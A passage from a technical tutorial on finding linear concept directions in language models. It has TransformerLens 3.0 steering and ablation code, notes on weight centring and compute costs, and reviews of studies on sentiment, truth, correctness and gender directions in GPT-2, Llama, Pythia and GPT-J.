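good = bridge.to_single_token(" good")
bad = bridge.to_single_token(" bad")

def gap(prompt, hooks=()):
    logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=list(hooks))
    return (logits[0, -1, good] - logits[0, -1, bad]).item()

def steer(resid, hook):
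    return resid + d[row]

def ablate(resid, hook):
    return resid - (resid @ u[row])[..., None] * u[row]

up = "The show was brilliant. Overall, the evening was"
down = "The show was dull. Overall, the evening was"

normal = gap(up) - gap(down)
steered = gap(down, [(name, steer)]) - gap(down)
remaining = gap(up, [(name, ablate)]) - gap(down, [(name, ablate)])
```

The function `gap` subtracts the model's score for " bad" from its score for " good". This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so a gap of 1.1 means the model assigns " good" about three times the probability of " bad".

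`normal` is how much the adjective changes the gap without any intervention. If the direction works for steering, `steered` should be positive, and comparing it with `normal` shows whether the effect is large. If the model depends on the direction to carry the show's sentiment forward, `remaining` should be closer to zero than `normal`. A random vector of the same length is a useful baseline for both tests.

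`steer` adds the full mean difference at every token. The code computed this vector at full stops, but the prompts end in "was", where it may have a different effect. You can restrict the change to the last token by replacing the function's body with `resid[:, -1] += d[row]` and `return resid`. To steer longer passages, you can call `generate` inside a `with bridge.hooks(...)` block. After the first generation step, the model normally processes only the newest token, so the function receives one position at a time.

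The function `ablate` sets the projection to zero. Jorgensen and colleagues found that activations share a large offset, so zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. If the projection is around 40 for favourable texts and 30 for unfavourable ones, setting it to zero removes the distinction but also moves every activation far outside its usual range. The model may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Replacing `resid @ u[row]` with `(resid - mid[row]) @ u[row]` sets the projection to the midpoint, 35 in this example, which removes the distinction with a smaller change.

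Later layers can also recompute sentiment from the information that remains after the ablation and write it along the direction again. To prevent this, you can attach the same function to the output of every layer from the chosen one onwards, though the sentiment direction may be different in those layers.

Two features of the June 2026 code can invalidate such tests without an error message. `run_with_hooks` skips any hook name it can't find, so a misspelled name leaves the model's output unchanged, just as a direction with no effect would. The `assert` line in the example guards against this. `run_with_cache` removes forward hooks from the points it has cached when it finishes. If you attach a steering function by hand and then cache several batches at the same point, the function may be active only for the first batch.

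`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when the call ends, but a hook attached with `add_hook` stays active and affects every later measurement until you call `remove_all_hook_fns()`.

### What version 3.0 changed

Code written before 2026 loads models with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. That class is TransformerLens's own implementation of the transformer. The maintainers had to fit every new kind of model into it, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Larson (2026) announced its replacement, TransformerBridge, on 17 April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. TransformerBridge keeps the model code from Hugging Face, whose library most researchers use to load open models, and adds hook points to that code. A separate adapter for each architecture identifies the embedding, the attention and the other parts of the Hugging Face model. The first release covered 48 architectures.

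The announcement listed several loading options as removed, including `n_devices`, which spreads a large model over several graphics cards, and `n_ctx`, which sets the maximum text length. By June the loading function accepted both again.

Version 3.0 also introduced the uniform `hook_in` and `hook_out` names. The documentation is unclear on whether the older names still work on a newly loaded bridge. The migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and `blocks.0.hook_in` returning the same tensor with no extra step. However, *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* and the table in *The Hook System* state that the older names become available only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

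For the residual stream, the source code supports the migration guide. The bridge registers the older names when it loads, and both `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` look up names in a list that includes them. The current names are still safer, because they work in either mode and Larson says the older ones may be removed in version 4.0.

The older name `hook_resid_mid` refers to the residual stream between attention and the MLP. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, the name points to `ln2.hook_in`, where the MLP's normalisation receives the full sum. The model structure page instead equates it with `attn.hook_out`, but that point holds only what attention adds to the stream. Models such as Pythia and GPT-J have no such point between attention and the MLP, because both take the stream entering the layer as input.

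### Why the same model can give two directions

The change most likely to affect a concept direction is that version 3.0 no longer modifies the model's weights when it loads them. `HookedTransformer` rewrote the weights by default to make them easier to analyse, while leaving the model's predictions the same. The bridge does this only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The default steps affect different vectors:

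| Step | What it does | Residual stream leaving each layer |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the next weight matrix | Same |
| `center_writing_weights` | Subtracts the mean from everything that a component writes to the stream | Changes |
| `center_unembed` | Shifts all the next-token scores at a position by the same amount | Same |
| `fold_value_biases` | Combines constant terms within attention | Same |

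Folding works because two linear steps in a row can become one. Let z be the activation just before LayerNorm applies its learned scale w and shift b. The next component then multiplies by a matrix W and adds B:

(z·diag(w) + b)W + B = z(diag(w)W) + (bW + B)

The right-hand side needs only one new matrix and one new constant. The change affects only how components read the stream, so the activations in the stream remain the same. The change does affect comparisons between a concept direction and the unembedding, whose columns now include the scale w. According to the source code, such comparisons are misleading without folding.

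Centring changes the stream but not the model's predictions. *further comments*, a set of technical notes in the library's repository, explains why. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries every time a component reads the stream, so adding the same number to all 768 entries makes no difference to the model. The stream effectively has 767 usable dimensions, and centring sets its value along the remaining one, the direction (1, 1, …, 1), to zero.

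A raw activation x and a centred activation x′ are therefore related by

x′ = x − mean(x)·(1, 1, …, 1)

and the mean-difference direction changes in the same way, from d to d′. The two scores differ by

x·d − x′·d′ = 768 × mean(x) × mean(d)

As a three-dimensional example, the raw direction (5, 1, 0) has mean 2, so the centred direction is (3, −1, −2), and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.73. The activations (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) differ by 1 in every entry, so the model treats them identically. Both score 3 along the centred direction, but they score 5 and 11 along the raw one.

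The difference in GPT-2 could be far smaller. If the raw direction has no more of its length along (1, 1, …, 1) than a random vector does, its cosine similarity with the centred direction is about 0.999. But LayerNorm removes this component before the rest of the model reads the residual stream, so nothing in the computation keeps it small. You can check by dividing the length of `d - d.mean(-1, keepdim=True)` by the length of `d`, which gives the cosine similarity.

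How much the mismatch matters also depends on how the direction is used. In steering, adding d or d′ gives the same output up to rounding, because every later LayerNorm removes the difference. But many researchers scale the direction to length 1 before multiplying it by a chosen strength. In the example, a raw direction scaled this way would have only 73% of the intended effect. Ablation along the raw direction can also give a different result, because the amount it removes depends on mean(x). A linear probe trained on raw activations can use the hidden component to classify texts, even though the model can't use it to produce its output.

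For GPT-2, subtracting the mean of each direction's entries from that direction solves most of this problem. The resulting direction gives the same scores on raw and centred activations, because adding a constant to every entry of an activation no longer changes its score. This does not work for Llama and other models whose normalisation only divides by the root mean square. A constant added to every entry does affect those models' outputs, so subtracting the mean could remove part of the concept.

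To reproduce a result from an older version, you can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` right after loading the model, before caching anything. It changes the weights in place, and you can only get the raw weights back by reloading the model. The maintainers warn against calling it twice. With `no_processing=True`, it sets up the older hook names but leaves the weights unchanged. After full processing, the next-token scores no longer match Hugging Face's, but the probabilities do, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

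### What a later layer costs

The embedding baseline doesn't require running any layers, because token embeddings can be looked up directly in `bridge.W_E`. GPT-2's full table has 50,257 rows and takes up only about 154 MB.

Computing an activation at a later layer requires running every layer before it. Each layer of GPT-2 small has about 7.1 million weights, and each weight takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token. So six layers take about 85 million operations per token, and all 12 layers plus the unembedding take about 247 million.

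If you already know which layer you want, you can use `stop_at_layer` to skip the later ones. For example, `stop_at_layer=6` runs only layers 0 to 5. For 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each, on a processor that performs 100 billion operations a second, those six layers take about 25 seconds, compared with about 75 for the full model.

To find the best layer you need all of them, but a single full pass provides them all. The storage is small as well:

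1,000 texts × 13 depths × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 40 MB

Saving every token instead of one per text would make the file about 30 times larger, increasing it from 40 MB to about 1.2 GB. With the 40 MB file on disk, computing a direction takes as long at layer 10 as at layer 2, and computing mean differences at all 13 depths takes a fraction of a second. If the model is already running for another purpose, such as answering a user, reading a concept at any layer adds only one dot product of 768 numbers per token.

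Model size affects compute and storage much more than the choice of layer does. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations per token, 57 times as many as GPT-2 small. If it has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the same 1,000 texts produce about 540 MB of activations. Labelling the texts can take more effort than running the model or storing its activations. At ten seconds per text, a person needs almost three hours to label 1,000 texts. Choosing the layer properly requires a second labelled set.

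Methods that search for a direction by its effect on the model's output also take a lot of compute. They can't use saved activations alone, because each change to the direction changes what the later layers compute. With 1,000 texts and 20 rounds of training, such a method makes 20,000 forward passes through at least part of the model and calculates gradients back through the later layers. The mean difference needs 1,000 forward passes and no gradients.

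## Sentiment and truth: comparing token embeddings with later layers

Measuring a concept takes very little compute if the embedding table already encodes it. The table should partly encode sentiment but not truth, because truth is a property of whole statements. Spelling depends only on the token, so it shows how much an embedding can encode when context doesn't matter.

### Spelling in the embedding table

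GPT-J receives token IDs as input, not letters, and its token embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained 26 linear probes on these embeddings, one for each possible first letter. They predicted a token's first letter by choosing the probe vector with the highest cosine similarity to its embedding. This was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% for GPT-J itself when prompted with two worked examples. They evaluated the probes on all 46,893 tokens made up only of letters, which would include the training tokens, so accuracy on new tokens may be a little lower.

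MW and JB then tested whether GPT-J uses these directions. For more than 1,000 tokens, they removed the embedding's component along the probe vector for each token's first letter, then ran the model on the modified embeddings. GPT-J still output the correct letter for about 94.5% of the tokens.

This doesn't show that the directions are irrelevant. For most tokens, only one of the 26 cosine similarities is positive, so it often remains the highest after being set to zero. After the removal, the cosine method still picked the right letter for 74.4% of tokens. Removing a probe's weight vector can also leave information that another linear classifier could use. When GPT-J made a mistake, it named the token's second letter about half the time, which suggests some connection between the probe directions and the model's spelling.

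The embedding can also hold information that the model fails to use. Linear probes could detect fairly well whether a token contained a given letter anywhere, but when MW and JB asked GPT-J the same yes-or-no question, it answered "yes" almost every time.

### Sentiment in single words

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled a template with matching positive or negative words:

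"I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is"

They trained on 55 adjectives and held out 30 for testing. At each layer they saved the activation at the adjective and computed a direction in five ways. The first three were the mean difference, logistic regression, and the first principal component, here of the activations themselves. The fourth used k-means to sort the activations into two clusters without labels and took the difference between the cluster centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), runs the model repeatedly to find the direction that most changes its prediction.

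The five methods mostly found similar directions. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the mean difference and logistic regression directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The other pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, and a random direction had a similarity close to zero with all of them.

Tigges and colleagues report k-means accuracy at each depth of GPT-2 small. The adjectives were new, the verbs came from the same template, and the adverbs came from a different template: "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination."

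| Layers run | New adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 32% |

The first row is the residual stream before any layer has run, which is the token embedding plus the position vector. For adjectives, no later layer can improve on that vector. The tests are small, however. The percentages are consistent with about a dozen items each for adjectives and verbs, and 38 for adverbs. With a dozen items, the difference between 83% and 100% is only two items.

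Adverbs need several layers before a direction can separate them by sentiment. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, adverb accuracy started at 50%, peaked at 95% after 11 layers, and was back at 50% at the end. Tokenization may explain part of the poor start. If the tokenizer splits an adverb into fragments and the activation comes from the last one, that fragment may be "ly" for both positive and negative adverbs. Early layers then have to combine the fragments before any direction can tell the two kinds apart. Tigges and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for French text in Pythia-2.8b, where the direction gave sensible readings in intermediate layers but not in the first two or so.

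The collapse in the last row fits the idea that the final layers prepare the prediction of the next token. In the template, a comma follows every adjective, so the final vectors at "wonderful" and "terrible" have to encode much the same prediction. But k-means finds the largest split in the data, which may not be sentiment, so a method that uses the labels might still find sentiment in the last layer.

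Directions from the first layer also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of projections and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The labels matched for 80% of tokens with the mean-difference direction and 89% with the logistic-regression direction, although the researchers checked GPT-4's labels only briefly. They also steered GPT-2 small by adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction to its first layer, which gradually turned the continuation of an enthusiastic review into a hostile one.

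### How context changes a word's sentiment

A word's token embedding is the same whether or not the word is negated, so Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples with negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". They projected the negated word's activation onto a sentiment direction after GPT-2 small's first layer and again at layer 10. Between the two, the projection moved to the other side of the average in 89% of examples when the direction came from the mean difference, in all of them with logistic regression, and in 78% with the principal component.

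They traced part of the mechanism for "I would not hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the word immediately before it if that word is "not", but ignores "always" in the same position. A neuron in the MLP of layer 3 then responds to "hesitate" only after a negation. Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to "but" after "not bad". These single examples don't fully explain how the model handles negation.

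To test the direction on whole sentences, the researchers used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. They ran Pythia-1.4b on pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along the direction, at a single layer. If u is the unit-length direction, x the original activation and y the activation from the opposite phrase, the new activation is

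x − (x·u)u + (y·u)u

The table gives the share of cases in which the swap reversed the model's prediction.

| Direction | Template reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The directions came from the template, so the treebank results measure transfer to natural text. Transfer was best near the middle of the model. This is better evidence for the middle layers than the adjective test, on which every layer except the last few had perfect accuracy. But each figure is the best across layers, so they are all somewhat inflated.

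DAS takes more computation than the mean difference, but it reversed three times as many treebank predictions. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because DAS trains directly on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit or push activations outside their normal range.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

A phrase's sentiment also appears at tokens other than its emotional words. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about two people with opposite tastes. Each person's sentence opens with a phrase and a comma, such as "John hates parties," or "Mary loves parties,". Both people are then invited to a gala, and the story stops just before the word for how one of them feels. The model had to choose between "excited" and "nervous".

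One experiment replaced the values that later attention heads take from certain tokens with values from the opposite story, keeping the attention weights fixed. Replacing the phrases and their commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%.

The effect grew with distance. The researchers put full stops after the phrases and added irrelevant text. With no added tokens, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. The ratio was 0.63 with ten added tokens and 1.15 with 22. This is a practical reason to collect activations at punctuation.

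Ablation shows how much the model depends on the direction. Tigges and colleagues used treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

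Removing the direction only at commas caused an 18-point drop. Replacing the entire comma activation with an average one caused a 19-point drop, so most of the sentiment information the model used at commas seems to lie along this single direction.

The remaining 12 points above chance suggest that one direction doesn't hold all the sentiment information, and Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could split into more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores this possibility using pairs of texts that describe the same event but differ in sentiment and in how they express it. It cites a 2025 study by Di Palma and colleagues in which linear classifiers could detect sentiment across the layers of LLaMA models of several sizes.

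### Truth and the layers where it appears

Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple true and false statements for their experiments on Llama 2. Some statements named the country a city is in, some translated Spanish words, and others compared numbers. They negated the first two kinds with "not" and joined statements about cities with "and" or "or". They also used larger, messier datasets from earlier work.

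Token embeddings carry almost no information about whether a statement in these datasets is true. The 1,980 "larger than" statements cover every ordered pair of 45 number words, so each true statement has a false counterpart with the same words. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and the researchers drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. The average embedding is therefore nearly the same for true and false statements, so a direction learned from embeddings should do no better than guessing, whichever estimator one uses.

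Marks and Tegmark plotted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations at each statement's closing punctuation mark. True and false statements were mixed together in the early layers and separated quickly in the early-middle layers. More complex statements, such as "It is the case both that … and that …", separated later. Most experiments on this model use layer 15 of 40.

A layer can separate true from false statements without having a single direction for truth. In early layers, true statements about cities separated from false ones among both affirmative and negated statements, but in opposite directions. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in "Paris is in France", which is true, and also in "Paris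 is not in France", which is false. A direction from an early layer could therefore do well on new affirmative statements and get negated ones backwards. Someone who tested only affirmative statements would not notice this and might choose that layer.

Model size had a similar effect. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

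### Transfer to other topics

A truth direction should correctly classify statements on topics that weren't used to find it. In the two larger models, directions learned from number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary, whichever estimator Marks and Tegmark used. The two topics have no obvious connection, which suggests that the directions track truth.

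One candidate is probability, since true statements are often more likely text. The probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. Negation reversed the relationship, giving correlations of −0.63 and −0.89. For example, "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false.

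Marks and Tegmark therefore trained further probes on ordinary text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged, so the truth directions must represent something besides probability. However, all the statements were uncontroversial, so the directions could represent "widely believed" rather than "true".

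Including negated statements in the training data improved transfer, mostly to negated Spanish statements. If association aligns with truth in half of the examples and with falsehood in the other half, it cancels in the mean difference. This improvement requires writing the negated statements but no extra compute.

The mean difference classified other topics about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models, but less well in the 7-billion-parameter one. Shifting activations along the mean difference, however, changed the larger models' answers more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction in 14 of 16 comparisons across four sets of truth data.

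Directions that classified truth better didn't always influence the output more. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data improved accuracy on Spanish vocabulary, but made the mean difference less effective at making false statements look true. Its score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, where 1 is a complete change. The mean difference between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 on the same test, although it classified truth poorly overall. One reason may be that the test used Spanish statements, where the true statements are nearly always the probable ones.

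These results come from 2023 models in a single family, but later work gives a reason to expect truth directions in other models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Working out whether the first statement is true therefore helps predict the next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Its activations separated true from false along a line only much later, and its predictions then improved. A single layer can therefore be enough to form a truth direction in a toy setting. In a large model, the depth at which the direction appears probably depends on how many layers the model needs to recall and combine the facts.

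### Correct answers in newer models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested a related concept, whether an answer is correct. They used five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged these differences across questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation had the highest projection onto this average.

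On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.0% to 61.1%. The lower figure comes from choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. A logistic regression probe trained on the same examples came within about two percentage points of this method's accuracy across the models and tasks.

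The choice of negative examples mattered much more than the estimator. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for a blank answer instead of wrong answers, accuracy fell to 35.1%. That direction was more consistent from question to question, but it mainly captured whether an answer was present.

The best layers were 56% to 70% of the way through the models. This is weak evidence about whether later layers are better, because the researchers only tried layers from a nominal 60% to 90% of each model's depth. They did not compare these layers with the embedding or with the 38% depth that Marks and Tegmark used.

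The direction from ARC-Challenge was also tested on other tasks in three small models. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with choosing the most probable answer.

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology exam questions | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history exam questions | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
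| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

A direction learned from TruthfulQA's own questions gained 38 to 45 points on that test, so the ARC direction missed most of the available gain. Part of the difference may be style, since many correct answers in TruthfulQA are cautiously worded, and a direction could pick up on that wording.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models keep different kinds of correctness in nearly independent directions, because most cosine similarities between tasks were below 0.17. The transfer results support task-specific directions, but the cosine similarities are weaker evidence. In the small Qwen model, the ARC and biology directions had a similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained 20 points on biology. Each exam subject, including biology, had only 10 to 30 examples for estimating its direction, and noise in the estimates lowers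 their cosine similarity even when the underlying directions agree.

The direction also failed on free-form answers. Using it to choose among five answers that the small Qwen model wrote for each trivia question lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The training answers had been short phrases, while the generated ones were often full sentences.

### Patterns that survive a change of vocabulary

Testing on new topics makes it harder for a direction to rely on particular words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using two vocabularies with no words in common. They wrote four-word sequences from each, following patterns such as ABBA and ABAB. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested them on the other.

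Averaged token embeddings could not pass this test, because ABBA and ABAB both contain each word twice. In Qwen3, the study's main model, transfer was best in the middle layers, where a second set of probes was worse at identifying the visible word.

The probes used only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream may still carry the word's identity from earlier layers. Even so, the result shows that higher layers are not always better. Middle layers do better for properties that depend on several tokens, such as negated sentiment, truth or a repeated pattern. For spelling, or for the usual sentiment of a common adjective, the embedding is already close to perfect, and using a later layer takes more computation for little benefit. The final layer was not the best choice in any of these experiments.

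### Word analogies in part of the space

A later layer encodes many things at once, and some of them can obscure the concept being studied. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeated the old word arithmetic with activations from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They placed each country and capital after the words "She travelled to" and saved the activation at the name's last token. They then computed analogies such as Athens − Greece + Poland and looked for the vector nearest the result. At best, this found the right answer about 50% of the time.

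They improved this result by changing the space in which they did the arithmetic. Earlier, they had found some attention heads that copy the meaning of a word and others that copy text letter for letter. They used the weights of each group to make a matrix that keeps the information those heads carry. With the matrix for meaning, the arithmetic did about as well on capitals as asking the model directly. For word forms, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", the matrix for literal text raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

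The activations therefore already contained the information, but the distances between whole vectors also depended on unrelated properties. Applying the matrix takes one extra multiplication per activation, which is negligible compared with running the model. Finding the right heads takes more work, and choosing between the two matrices requires knowing whether the concept concerns meaning or form.

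Some relations may have no consistent direction. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on GPT-J and OLMo, another open model. Relations whose word pairs often appear together in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while relations with rarer pairs, such as company and chief executive, did not.

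## Gender in GPT-J: cheap and expensive methods compared

For sentiment, the method that took the most computation also had the largest effect on the model's output. Fabien Roger, writing for SaferAI, an organisation that aims to audit advanced AI models, examined the same trade-off for gender. He compared several ways to find a gender direction in GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021. Newer models may store gender differently, but some of the differences between the methods follow from their mathematics and apply to any model.

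### The swap test

Roger's test uses two prompts that differ in one word, such as "but her favorite color is" (A) and "but his favorite color is" (B). He ran GPT-J on both prompts up to a chosen layer. At every token position, he replaced the component of B's activation along a unit-length direction u with the component from A, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment, and ran the remaining layers on the altered activations. If u holds all the gender information that those layers use, the model should predict the next word as if B contained "her" instead of "his".

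To score the result, Roger picked a word whose probability depends on gender, such as "pink". Let S be the logarithm of that word's probability. The success rate is

(S after the swap − S for B) / (S for A − S for B)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If "pink" has a probability of 10⁻² after A and 10⁻⁴ after B, a swap that raises it to 10⁻³ has a success rate of 50%.

A good direction can have a low success rate if the prompts also differ in something besides gender. The swap leaves that other difference in place, so the score is only a lower bound. A high rate can also mislead, because the test doesn't penalize a direction that carries more than gender. For example, swapping the whole activation would score 100%. Roger therefore repeated the swap on prompts about politics and facts, which a gender direction should not affect.

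A perfect score is also easy to get at the token embedding. Let v be the embedding of "her" minus the embedding of "his", and let u be v scaled to length 1. If x_A and x_B are the two activations at that token, the swap gives

x_B + ((x_A − x_B)·u)u = x_B + v = x_A

A direction that works only by replacing one gendered word with another may fail on prompts that express gender through other words, so the test needs different sentences from the training data. For complex concepts, Roger also took success in the first or last layers as a sign that the swap was only exchanging tokens.

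### How each method finds its direction

The training prompts were short phrases such as "She took" and "He took", after which the model should favour "her" or "his". Roger wrote five sentence patterns for training and 11 for testing, and some of the test patterns were much harder.

The simplest candidate is the unembedding column for "she" minus the column for "he", which needs no training data. A second is an ordinary linear probe trained to distinguish activations from female and male sentences. Roger treated the activation at each token position as a separate training example.

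RLACE comes from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Its aim is to find the direction whose removal does the most damage to a classifier. For one direction, the problem is

min over w, max over u: average loss of a classifier with weights w on x − (x·u)u

The algorithm alternates between changing w to lower the loss and changing u to raise it. In practice, it adjusts a full projection matrix and converts it to a single direction at the end. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the loss did not converge smoothly. They repeatedly trained a fresh classifier on the projected data and stopped when that classifier did no better than always guessing the larger class.

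Roger's own method, causal direction extraction (CDE), applies gradient descent to the swap test itself. If p_A is the model's next-token distribution for prompt A and p_swap is the distribution after the swap, CDE finds the unit-length direction that minimises the sum over all training pairs of

KL(p_A ‖ p_swap) + KL(p_swap ‖ p_A)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The loss uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a word such as "pink" for every training pair. DAS, the compute-heavy method from the sentiment experiments, also trains on the effect of a swap, but its loss uses particular target words.

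### Results across layers, sentences and languages

Roger ran the comparison at each of five layers of GPT-J. The probe's direction did almost as poorly on the swap test as she-minus-he. The she-minus-he direction worked on simple prompts at the last layer, just before the model multiplies by the unembedding columns for "she" and "he", but failed in the middle of the network.

RLACE did much better, and was the only one of these three methods to give directions that also worked on harder prompts, such as "Her favorite color is" or "Arden loves to dance, but", where the model has to choose between "she" and "he". Its directions also worked to some extent on French sentences, although all the training data was in English. CDE did slightly better than RLACE and also transferred to the harder prompts and to French.

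The French result is the best evidence here that the direction tracks more than a pair of English words. The "Arden" prompts are harder to interpret because replacing "dance" with "fight" changes the activity as well as the gender implied by stereotype. A successful swap suggests that the model uses the same direction for stated gender and for gender inferred from stereotypes.

Directions from different layers could have low cosine similarities with each other, so one computed at layer 7 may not work at layer 20. At layer 7, methods whose directions were closer to CDE's tended to score higher. Roger took this as weak evidence that there is one right direction at that layer.

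CDE was less successful with other concepts. For American politics, Roger used prompts such as "A state which is Republican is said to be", with a third as many examples as for gender. The direction worked badly and also affected the gender tests. For truth, he gave the model five obviously true or five obviously false facts and asked it to complete a sixth. The resulting directions worked to some extent, but only those from the middle layers transferred to new examples.

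The probe's failure was also partly specific to GPT-J. The probe did better when Roger repeated the work on the 48-layer version of GPT-2. On that model, the direction that most raises "she" relative to "he", found with a single gradient calculation, did almost as well as RLACE on the swap test but transferred less well.

### Running times

| Method | Main computation | Time for GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
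| She minus he | Subtracting two columns | Almost none |
| Mean difference | One forward pass per prompt, then two averages | About a second for 1,000 short prompts |
| CDE | Repeated passes through the later layers, with gradients | About 15 minutes |
| RLACE | Repeated updates to a large matrix | Usually a few hours |

Roger reported the times for CDE and RLACE, and ran CDE on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. He had not optimised his CDE code, and he used the original RLACE implementation. The time for the mean difference is an estimate. GPT-J needs about 12 billion operations per token, so 1,000 prompts of eight tokens take about 10¹⁴ operations, or one second at roughly a third of an A100's peak speed.

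RLACE is slow even though it works on saved activations. After each update to the projection matrix, it computes all the matrix's eigenvectors, and the work grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues first compressed their activations to 300 dimensions, where each eigenvector computation takes about 2,500 times less arithmetic than at GPT-J's 4,096.

Roger's original comparison left out the mean difference. He later tested it on gender in models of several sizes and described it as "pretty close to RLACE" in practice and "extremely cheap to compute". He also reported that repeated runs of RLACE gave different directions. At layer 7, removing the RLACE direction had disturbed the politics and facts prompts slightly more than removing the CDE direction, and he later suggested that an unlucky RLACE run could explain this.

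### What changed after publication

Roger later added a note that he was less enthusiastic about CDE because of two further experiments. In the first, he made training pairs automatically by swapping the pronouns and names in ordinary web text. CDE worked much worse on this data, while ablation with the mean difference still worked reasonably well. CDE's advantage may therefore have depended on his handwritten prompts, in which gender nearly always affects the next word. The mean difference needs only the labels, but CDE learns from gender's effect on the next word, which is small in most web text.

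In the second experiment, he ablated the gender direction and ran the model on gender-bias benchmarks. This did not consistently reduce the measured bias, so a direction can control whether the model predicts "she" or "he" on test prompts without controlling the stereotypes that benchmarks measure.

Ravfogel and colleagues had similarly found that erasing gender in BERT did little to reduce bias. They used short online biographies labelled by gender and profession, and measured how much more often a classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, removing one RLACE direction lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6%, close to guessing. The average difference in recognition rates between men and women fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

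### Why removing a classifier's direction leaves gender readable

In the two-dimensional example with correlated noise, removing a classifier's direction left the class partly readable. In BERT without fine-tuning, the same step had almost no effect. A linear classifier predicted the gender of a biography's subject with 99.3% accuracy, and after Ravfogel and colleagues removed its direction, a new classifier still reached 99.0%. When they removed one RLACE direction instead, accuracy fell to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger class.

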